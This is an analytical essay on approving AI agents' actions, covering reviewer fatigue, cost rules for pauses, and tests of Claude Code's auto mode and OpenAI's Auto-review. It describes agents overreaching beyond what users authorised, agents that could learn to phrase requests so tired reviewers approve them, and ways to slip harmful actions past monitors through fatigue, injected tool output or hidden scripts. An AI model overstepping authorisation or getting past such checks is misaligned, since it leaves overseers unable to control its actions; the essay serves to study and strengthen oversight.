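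Rarity isn't the only possible cause of the fall from 17% to 5%. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. The paper attributes most misses of the rarer targets to wandering attention. Fifty prompts into a session, a tester might be bored, tired or convinced that every prompt is harmless, and we can't tell which from Anthropic's figures.

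If rarity does matter, it favors action-triggered checkpoints. If one of the eight irreversible calls in the earlier 1,000-call run is harmful, a person who reviews only the irreversible calls sees one harmful request in eight, compared with one in a thousand for a person who reviews every call.

The advantage is smaller than it looks. A target rate of one in eight is still low enough to cause many misses in visual search, where people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of trials. Most runs also contain no harmful call. If only one run in a hundred contains one, one in 800 of the requests the reviewer sees will be harmful.

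### Does reviewing weaken the reviewer?

Approving an agent's work for months might make people worse at overseeing it, an effect that no single session can show. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more of a job a machine does, the less practice the human operator gets, so the operator is least prepared in the rare moment when the machine needs help. A developer who no longer writes database commands may gradually lose the ability to spot errors in them.

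Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may train agents on signals such as whether users approve their actions. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that write requests that way, even if nobody intended it. Users will then find it even harder to notice a bad request, so approval rates could rise while the quality of review falls.

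The argument is plausible, but its evidence comes mostly from other kinds of automation, studies of people writing or making decisions with AI, and developers' accounts of their own experience, rather than from experiments on approvals. The fall within Anthropic's sessions doesn't show a loss of skill, because a tester who is bored after 50 prompts may be fine the next morning. To measure the longer-term effect, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months.

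People might also adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search engine results. Mitchell and colleagues respond that a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as the work proceeds. This difference is real, but people may still learn which requests deserve a closer look, as many of the developers Salerno and colleagues surveyed believe they have.

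The paper recommends that reviewers take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI. It also recommends that companies give the decision to someone who doesn't benefit from a quick approval. This fits the evidence well, since both the developers who approve in a rush and the testers in Anthropic's experiment had their own task to finish. But an independent reviewer may know less about the task, and would need time to find out whether the user wanted an action.

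Mitchell and colleagues also suggest "canaries", which are known errors that a company plants to see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's experiment used essentially this method. A company could test its own staff this way by occasionally replacing the text of a request with text describing a dangerous action, and making sure nothing happens if someone approves it. It would then have a miss rate for its own reviewers and requests, which is more useful than one from somebody else's testers.

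Canaries may be less effective at making people more alert. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, a team led by Jeremy Wolfe tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only one helped, which was adding short periods when targets were common and people got feedback, but it also caused more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also describes people's tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases didn't improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each case.

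The evidence on slowing people down is mixed, since Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which a forced delay did reduce the shift in threshold. This matters for the minimum review time that Shavit and colleagues raised as a possible defence against rubber-stamping. A delay gives reviewers time to read a request, but they may just wait for the button to become active. A company could use canaries to find out which its own reviewers do, as long as it doesn't plant so many that they start to assume every alarming request is a test.

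## How many pauses are worth their cost?

A company that has tested its reviewers with planted errors knows roughly how often they stop a harmful action. It can use that rate to work out whether a pause is worth the interruption.

### A rule for one call

Suppose an agent proposes a call that has probability p of being harmful, and a harmful call would cost the company L dollars. If the reviewer stops a harmful call with probability d, a pause saves p × d × L dollars on average.

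The pause itself costs c, which covers the reviewer's time and the delay. The reviewer may also refuse a good call. The chance that the call is good is 1 − p, the chance that the reviewer wrongly refuses a good call is f, and the company then loses V, the value of letting it run. The pause is worth its cost if

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × V

With illustrative values of p = 0.001, L = $10,000, c = $2, f = 0.08 and V = $5, the right side is $2 + 0.999 × 0.08 × $5, or about $2.40. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful calls, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the pause saves only $1.36 and isn't worth it. If the reviewer catches 89%, as the automated reviewer in the same experiment did, the pause saves $8.90 and is worth it.

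The break-even loss is $2.40 / (p × d), which is about $17,600 with the weaker reviewer and $2,700 with the stronger one. Under this rule, a company whose reviewers miss a lot should use fewer pauses, at least until it improves the reviews. The example uses the same c for both reviewers to isolate the effect of d. An automated check would usually cost far less than $2.

Two dollars pays for two minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. In the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took between 16 and 39 seconds depending on the screen, or 27 to 64 cents at that wage. The rest of the $2 allows for the interruption to the reviewer's other work and the agent's waiting time. The 8% for f is close to the share of harmless requests that people in that study refused when they saw only a short description.

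The same arithmetic can show when a more detailed approval screen is worth its cost. In that study, people caught 30.8 percentage points more of the harmful requests with the ledger screen than with the short description. But they took 17 seconds longer to decide and refused 14.2% of harmless requests instead of 8.3%. With V still at $5, the extra cost is about 57 cents per request. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the ledger is worth it for losses above about $1,900, provided it helps as much when harmful requests are rare as it did in the study.

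*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a simpler rule, under which an agent should ask a person when its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L. With c at $2 and L at $10,000, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 5,000. The rule counts only the person's labour as the cost of asking, so it implicitly assumes that the person always answers correctly. If the person catches only 13.6% of mistakes, the threshold rises to about 1 in 680, and counting wrong refusals would raise it further.

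*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) accounts for the helper's reliability. It considers a junior agent that can hand its task to a senior one. At the last step, the junior should hand over if its confidence is below q − γ/L, where q is the senior's chance of success, γ is the cost of the handover and L is the loss from failure. If q is 95%, γ is $20 and L is $1,000, the threshold is 93%. An unreliable senior can make the outcome worse because its work replaces the junior's. But a checkpoint reviewer who misses a harmful call adds only the cost of the pause, because the agent would have made the call anyway.

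### When nobody can put a limit on the loss

Suppose the call in the first example also has a tiny chance of causing a $1 billion disaster. If that chance is one in a million, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful calls saves a further $136 on average, and the pause is clearly worth it. If the chance is one in a billion, the further saving is 14 cents, and the pause still isn't worth it. No company has enough experience with its agents to tell these two probabilities apart, so the decision to pause depends on a guess. If L has no upper limit, following the rule means pausing before any call with the slightest chance of harm.

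Averages are also a poor guide to losses that would end the company. A firm can treat an occasional $500 mistake as a running cost, but if one mistake bankrupts it, there are no later calls to spread the loss over.

A pause is weak protection against such losses anyway, since even a reviewer who catches 89% of disasters misses about one in nine. It is usually better to limit the loss first, for example with a snapshot or a cap on transfers that the agent can't change. If the cap is $500 per payment and the agent can't get around it by splitting payments, the company can again put a credible value on L. If the company can't limit the loss, it should decide in advance whether to require approval every time or forbid the action altogether, and the $2 cost of a pause matters little to that decision.

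### How fatigue changes the calculation

The rule treats each pause separately, but reviewers may become less careful as requests accumulate. If d falls from 17% to 5% over a session, as it did in Anthropic's experiment, the saving from a pause in the first example falls from $1.70 to $0.50, and the break-even loss rises from about $14,000 to $48,000.

If fatigue causes the decline, an unnecessary pause also makes later pauses less useful. Suppose each review lowers d by 0.02, and ten more requests follow, each with an expected loss (p × L) of $10. The reviewer then misses an extra 10 × 0.02 × $10 = $2 in expected harm, which raises the cost of the unnecessary pause from $2.40 to $4.40.

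Turan simulated this effect in June 2026. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews, and then loses 0.02 of reliability with each further review until it reaches 0.2. After n reviews, reliability is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

If C is 25, reliability is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to the same 125 coding actions, with the same guard referring an action to a reviewer when its risk score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lets more dangerous actions run without review, while lowering it tires the reviewer with safe ones.

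| Reviews before fatigue begins (C) | Best share to refer | Harmful actions let through at that share | Harmful actions let through if all are referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When C is 25, the least harm gets through if the guard refers 80 of the 125 actions (64%). The reviewer judges about 15 of those 80 at the lowest reliability. If the guard refers all 125, the reviewer judges about 60 at the lowest reliability, and more harm gets through.

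This result comes from a simulation, and Turan stresses that it depends on the assumed fatigue curve. If the simulated reviewer never tired, referring every action would let no harm through. Nobody has measured how many agent actions a person can review before getting worse at it, or whether the decline is close to 0.02 per review.

The 64% isn't a sensible target for ordinary work either, because about two-thirds of the actions in the set were dangerous (Turan labelled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or a block). The simulated reviewer is also much better than the people in Anthropic's experiment, catching a larger share when completely exhausted (20%) than they did at the start of a session (17%).

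An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with C at 25, if the guard refers 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. If the guard refers 26%, the success rate stays at zero until about 100 harmless actions. After about 250, this guard's reviewer is exhausted too, and the attack succeeds about 80% of the time.

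A company could also divide the requests among more people. If three reviewers shared the 80 requests, each would get about 27, and the model predicts almost no misses from fatigue. Total review time would stay the same, but each reviewer would have to know enough about the agent's work to judge its requests.

### When mistakes are common and correctable

Even without fatigue, there can be too many pauses or too few. Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise agents and used what they saw to develop a model for placing checks during a task. When a result looked wrong, people usually went back through the history from the beginning, found the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the later steps. The model estimates how long each of these stages takes.

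In the main experiment, people spent 13% of the time confirming the agent's work, 9% looking for mistakes and 78% waiting for the agent. Adding checks increased the time spent confirming but cut the time spent looking for mistakes by 17% and redoing steps by 22%. Each check also took 38% less time, because people had to consider only the most recent steps. How long a pause takes therefore depends partly on how much the agent has done since the last one.

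Compared with a single check at the end, the time saved was 7.5% for image editing, 15.6% for the cooking game and 17.4% for shopping, an average of 13.5%. Zhou and colleagues also simulated schedules that placed checks at random. Those with a moderate number of checks were faster than those with very few or very many, and the model's schedule was slightly faster than the fastest random one. The best schedule can be unevenly spaced. When four steps in the middle of a 16-step task were only 75% reliable and the others 90% or 95%, the model concentrated its checks around those four.

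The model assumes that people recognise a mistake whenever they look for one, so d is effectively 1. But in the study with eight people, participants missed a mistake in five of 40 trials. The main experiment included a mistake in six of each person's seven trials, which probably kept people alert.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a formula for the share of actions to leave unreviewed when one error can cause others. Let a be that share, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β a measure of how strongly errors spread. The expected cost per action is

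(1 − a) × c + a × h × (1 + βa)

If errors don't spread (β = 0), the company should review everything when h is greater than c, and nothing when h is less than c. If errors spread, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is a = (c − h) / (2βh), provided a is between 0 and 1. In the book's example, h is a third of c and the cheapest share is 0.78, so a person should review about a fifth of actions. This implies that β is about 1.28, but nobody has measured β for agents in use.

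The formula assumes that reviewers are perfect and that all actions are equally risky. A company that can identify the riskier actions should review those. Reviewing the riskiest 5% of its agent's actions might protect it more than reviewing a random 20%.

### What review costs in practice

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, and payments for the language model 20% to 25%. If the cost of oversight is proportional to the number of reviews, halving the number of reviews would cut variable costs by more than a third. For opening bank accounts, McKinsey expects experts to review 10% to 20% of runs. These figures come from its own analysis and work with clients, and it doesn't report how many mistakes the reviews catch.

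*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service that compared chats started by an AI agent with similar chats handled entirely by people. When software brought in a person because the agent had reached the limits of its abilities, the chat took 19.1% longer, but customer ratings were about the same. When the software brought in a person because the customer had become upset, the chat took 40.8% longer, and the person was much less able to restore the quality of service. These were handovers, not approvals, but they suggest that intervening late can add more delay and achieve less.

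Many companies can tolerate some delay. According to *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 66% of the deployed agents in a survey are allowed to take minutes or longer to respond, and only five of 20 cases studied through interviews needed answers in real time. An agent that prepares insurance paperwork can wait two minutes for approval, but a voice agent on the phone can't. But the paperwork may still be late if the reviewer has gone home for the weekend.

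*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes command-by-command review of coding agents as a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or several run at once. Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its business customers complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). Time saved on approvals may explain part of the difference, but more productive developers may also be more likely to choose auto mode. The figure also doesn't measure the quality of the additional changes.

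Software checks are much faster than human review. Chen and colleagues' automated reviewer takes 1.57 seconds per step, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent's own work. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* reports that checks against fixed rules take a few millionths of a second.

For a run of 1,000 calls, fixed rules would therefore add almost no time, and an automated reviewer would add about 26 minutes. A person who spent 16 seconds on each call, the median for a short description in the study by Hossain and colleagues, would need about four and a half hours. If the person reviewed only eight irreversible calls, as in the earlier example, at 33 seconds each with the ledger, the reviews would take less than five minutes. But the agent might wait much longer than that for the person to notice the requests.

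A company can measure most of these costs itself. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds a measure of how often people approve something without opening the available evidence. These records help estimate c and may reveal careless reviews, but the company still needs to plant errors to measure d.

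### Why one threshold can't serve every kind of work

The number of pauses depends heavily on the kind of work, so the 0.8% share of irreversible calls in Anthropic's sample is a poor guide to how often an agent that mostly sends emails would pause. The value of each pause also varies.

The table shows four hypothetical agents over one day. The last column shows the result of applying the rule with a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful calls, with c, f and V unchanged.

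| Work | Calls | Irreversible or high-stakes calls | Loss from a harmful call | A pause is worth it if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing code in a test copy | 1,000 | 0 | $10 | Never worth it |
| Answering customers' emails | 300 | 100 | $50 | 1 in 3 |
| Paying invoices | 200 | 40 | $2,000 | About 1 in 110 |
| Changing a live database | 50 | 5 | $1 million | About 1 in 57,000 |

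Suppose the company makes every agent pause when the chance of harm is above 1 in 1,000. If one email in 100 contains a harmful mistake, every email needs approval, although each pause saves only about 7 cents. Database changes need no approval if one in 10,000 is harmful, even though each pause would save $13.60 on average.

A single dollar limit would also work badly. A $5,000 payment to a supplier the company has used for ten years may be safer than a $500 payment to a new one. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB writes that a large transfer to a new counterparty may need human judgement, while assembling documents within strict permissions may not. The rule also leaves out audit and accountability, for which he says a bank may need some checkpoints even if the reviewer rarely changes anything.

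A threshold on expected loss, p × L, would be better because it combines the probability and size of the harm. But the other values also vary between kinds of work. A database engineer may catch more bad database changes than a customer-service manager would, and a wrongly refused payment may lead to a late fee, while a wrongly refused email would only need to be rewritten.

Thresholds written as percentages can also make the workload hard to see. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends converting them into the number of cases people will have to handle. A check that wrongly flags 5% of calls sends a reviewer 50 unnecessary requests a day if the agent makes 1,000 calls a day, but only two or three if it makes 50.

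The four agents would send 145 requests a day if every irreversible or high-stakes call needed approval. If one person reviewed them all, starting with the emails, Turan's model with C at 25 predicts that the person would catch only 20% of harmful database changes. The company would do better to rank the requests by expected savings per minute of review, and refer only as many as the reviewer can judge carefully. With these numbers, the five database changes would probably come first, followed by the riskiest payments. Most of the emails could go out without approval, and someone could read a sample of them afterwards.

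## Can an automated reviewer take the person's place?

A company that can't have people carefully review every risky action could have a language model do some of the work. Microsoft's ActionGuard uses one for ambiguous browser clicks but still asks the user about the risky ones. In Claude Code's auto mode, the model decides, and it blocked far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers. That experiment didn't show whether the model can replace a person who reads each request carefully, or how well it handles actions that aren't clearly dangerous.

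### How auto mode reviews a call

Many calls never reach the automated reviewer. According to Anthropic, calls that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately, and so do calls the user has specifically allowed. Edits to files in the project folder also skip review, because users can inspect them with version control. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, needs the reviewer's approval. The harness suspends the user's broadest permission rules while auto mode is on, because a rule that allows any Python script would let the agent run almost anything without review.

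Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in Git), and the agent tries to delete branches from the server the whole team uses. In the first stage, the reviewer model answers only yes or no to whether it should block the call, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most calls pass this stage and run immediately. If the model flags a call, it reviews the same information in a second stage, where it reasons before answering. In this case it should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

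The second stage reduces false alarms but increases misses. On 10,000 real calls from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of acceptable calls, compared with 0.4% for both stages together. On a separate set of real overreaching actions, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer that, for example, the user has already agreed to a deletion. It withholds the results because they may contain injected instructions. A separate filter scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

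In Anthropic's tests, including the explanations and results made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked actions the user had plainly requested. Under the chosen arrangement, if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

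After a refusal, the harness gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way instead of trying to get around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to only one retry. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the run if there is no way to ask. This fallback helps when the reviewer refuses too much, but not when it approves something harmful, because the harness doesn't ask the user about approved calls.

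### What 52 actions can show

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026. The 17% miss rate comes from 52 actions, of which the reviewer missed about nine. By a standard calculation, the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample is also far too small to give separate rates for deletions, deployments and credentials.

Anthropic found the actions in sessions where an employee refused the action or where someone or something flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed. The reviewer might miss a larger share of that overreach. The 0.4% false-alarm rate is based on many more calls, but they also came from a single company's staff.

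There were few misses, and in most of those Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite earlier work on the server. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

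### From option to default

In March, Anthropic recommended auto mode mainly to people who were running the agent without any checks. It called the mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action by hand.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions a week later. Enterprise and API customers still had to turn it on. On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on individual and team subscriptions the following week. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code now starts in auto mode on every plan and falls back to manual approval if auto mode isn't available.

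Anthropic's March and August positions are compatible, because in August it compared auto mode with the average user instead of a careful one. But a default also applies to careful users, who may not realise they have given up a better check.

Anthropic based its case for the change partly on a comparison of flagged sessions, in which serious unrequested harm was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than under manual approval (6.3%). Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

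The sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and the percentages don't show how often Anthropic's safety systems flagged each kind of session. Suppose they flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. Auto mode would then be slightly worse, with serious harm in about seven sessions per 100,000, compared with about six in manual mode.

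A model graded both how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Auto mode's own reviewer erred most often on the second judgement. If the grading model makes the same mistake, it will count some overreach as requested and miss the kind of harm that auto mode tends to let through. Anthropic doesn't report having people check the grades.

Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But the attempts succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Claude models without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence of how much the reviewer adds. In a pilot that Anthropic ran with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the reviewer missed 12% of deliberately malicious actions at first and 7% after Anthropic made improvements.

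### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. The agent works freely in a sandbox, and the automated reviewer considers only requests to go beyond it, for example to reach a blocked website or change files elsewhere. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The agent takes 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approves 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent finds a safer way four times and asks the user three times. With manual approval, the user would receive all 720 requests.

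OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, explains that the reviewer sees the agent's tool calls and their results, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also make read-only checks, although it rarely does. It might therefore be able to check who owns job abc123, which auto mode's reviewer can't do from the messages and calls alone. But because the reviewer sees tool results, text injected into them can reach it.

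The harness interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn. A user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can refuse the retry too.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's own users had approved. This suggests that it rarely blocks requests users would allow, but agreeing with users doesn't prove good judgement if they approve requests without reading them. It refused 90.3% of made-up cases of overreach, a miss rate of 9.7%. OpenAI's tests used made-up cases and Anthropic's used 52 real ones, so the results are too different to show which product is safer.

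Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer isn't a security guarantee and that both human and automated testers misled it into approving commands. The reviewer also can't catch harm inside the sandbox, because it never receives calls that stay there. OpenAI's own setup, described in *Running Codex safely*, combines the reviewer with limits on which websites and servers the agent can reach.

### What independent tests found

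*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) reports the least favourable results for auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, gives the agent 128 routine computer maintenance requests. The requests are often vague, and the items the agent may change closely resemble items it must leave alone. For example, a user might ask it to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when a colleague has a job with a similar name.

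The agent attempted 142 actions that the user had not authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81.0%). Fifty-one of the 142 were edits to files in the project folder, which skip review. The reviewer received the other 91 and allowed 64 (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 acceptable actions it received (31.9%). Auto mode's overall false-alarm rate was higher for requests concerning live or shared systems than for those concerning less important ones (34.8% compared with 9.2%), while its miss rate was only somewhat lower (74.7% compared with 88.1%).

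Ji and colleagues stress that these figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their requests to be difficult. They also tested one model in April 2026, before Anthropic made several improvements. A language model judged which actions were unauthorised, though it agreed with a person on 44 of the 50 actions checked.

The gap for file edits may matter less in practice than in the test, where the lists of jobs and stored data were files in the project folder. In most companies, editing a local list wouldn't cancel a job on a server. But some companies keep settings for live systems in project files and apply changes automatically, so an edit could do serious damage before anyone inspects it.

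*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested what auto mode would permit if an agent proposed it. In everyday tasks such as banking, the agent was made to issue calls that the task didn't need, such as a transfer to a stranger. The scoring counts wrongly allowing an irreversible transfer 27 times as much as wrongly allowing a harmless read. By this measure, auto mode let through 30% of the unneeded calls, compared with 8% to 13% for the four other systems in the main comparison. A simple list of permitted tools, with no check on the details of a call, let through 36%.

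However, auto mode refused only four to eight of 316 legitimate calls, while the other systems refused between 17 and 127. The agent didn't issue every call it was asked to make, so auto mode's score covers only a subset. An agent working normally might never propose most of these calls, so the result shows how much auto mode relies on the agent to behave well, but not how often harm would follow.

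*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines harm hidden in the scripts that a command runs. For example, two projects can use the same command to remove temporary files, but one project's script also deletes the source code.

A system called Caper runs the command in a sandbox first and gives a reviewer model a short report of what changed. If the model rejects the change, Caper restores the earlier state. The experiments used 682 coding tasks with various risks, and another 102 in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file.

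| Setup | Coding tasks that ended in harm | Tasks with a harmful tool that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Caper in the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% |

The most useful comparison is between the two middle rows, which used the same harness and models. With the report, the share of harmful-tool tasks that ended in harm fell by about nine-tenths. In the researchers' own harness, the share of harmless versions of these tasks that the reviewer blocked also fell, from 61.8% without the report to 1.0% with it, so the reviewer wasn't preventing harm by refusing more of everything.

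Wu and colleagues were testing their own system. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer and a model from another company as the agent, so the figures don't measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it. Caper also can't help with actions whose effects leave the sandbox. Nobody can send a payment or an email as a trial and then take it back, so the reviewer still has to predict the effects of many of the actions that most need a checkpoint.

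### The dispute over replacing people

The best argument for automated review is that the realistic alternative is often worse, because many users had already stopped reading requests or turned them off. A model doesn't get bored after 50 requests. Willison agrees, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He doubts that any automated reviewer could stop a malicious software package that the agent has been told to install, and he prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

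The tests by Wu and colleagues support his doubt about hidden code, but they don't favour human review, because a person who sees only an ordinary command would be fooled as easily as the model. Both need better evidence, but the model can read a report on every command, while a person may lose patience.

A reviewer model may also share the agent's blind spots, particularly if the same company trained both on similar data. The evidence is indirect. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten models reviewed correct and incorrect code that the same ten had written. Seven of them, including all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect code. The other three were stricter, but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Judging whether code is correct differs from judging whether a command is permitted, but the experiment shows that a second model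 isn't automatically a good check on the first.

Shared blind spots also make failures less independent. People at different companies may miss different things, but every customer of the same product has the same reviewer. An attacker who finds a request that the reviewer wrongly approves may be able to use it against many companies.

Neither the agent nor the reviewer can know wishes that the user hasn't expressed. A user may want to keep an old file for sentimental reasons, or may be happy for the agent to make a call they never requested. Referring such cases to the user seems sensible, but people in Yan's experiment approved 46% of the overreach that the automated reviewer referred to them. Some of these approvals were probably careless, but others may have reflected what people wanted. If the reviewer had refused everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but it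 would also have blocked some actions the users wanted and three that their tasks required.

Automated review also makes responsibility harder to assign. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a study of who can authorise actions in Codex, finds that the reviewer model replaces the user as the approving authority when Auto-review is on. If that model approves a disastrous deletion, the user never agreed to it, and OpenAI has warned that the product offers no guarantee. The company using the agent will probably still have to answer to its customers, but it may have no employee who decided to take the risk. Manual approval at least identifies a person, although a click at the end of a long day is a poor basis for blame. A company could instead make someone responsible for deciding which actions the model may approve and for testing how often it is wrong.

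In March, Anthropic said that auto mode was not a "drop-in replacement" for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. When it made the mode the default in August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The user's own permission rules apply before the automated review, so a company should be able to require a person's approval for deployments and changes to a live database while the model handles ordinary commands. But someone has to write those rules, because a user who accepts the default may not be asked to approve such a change.
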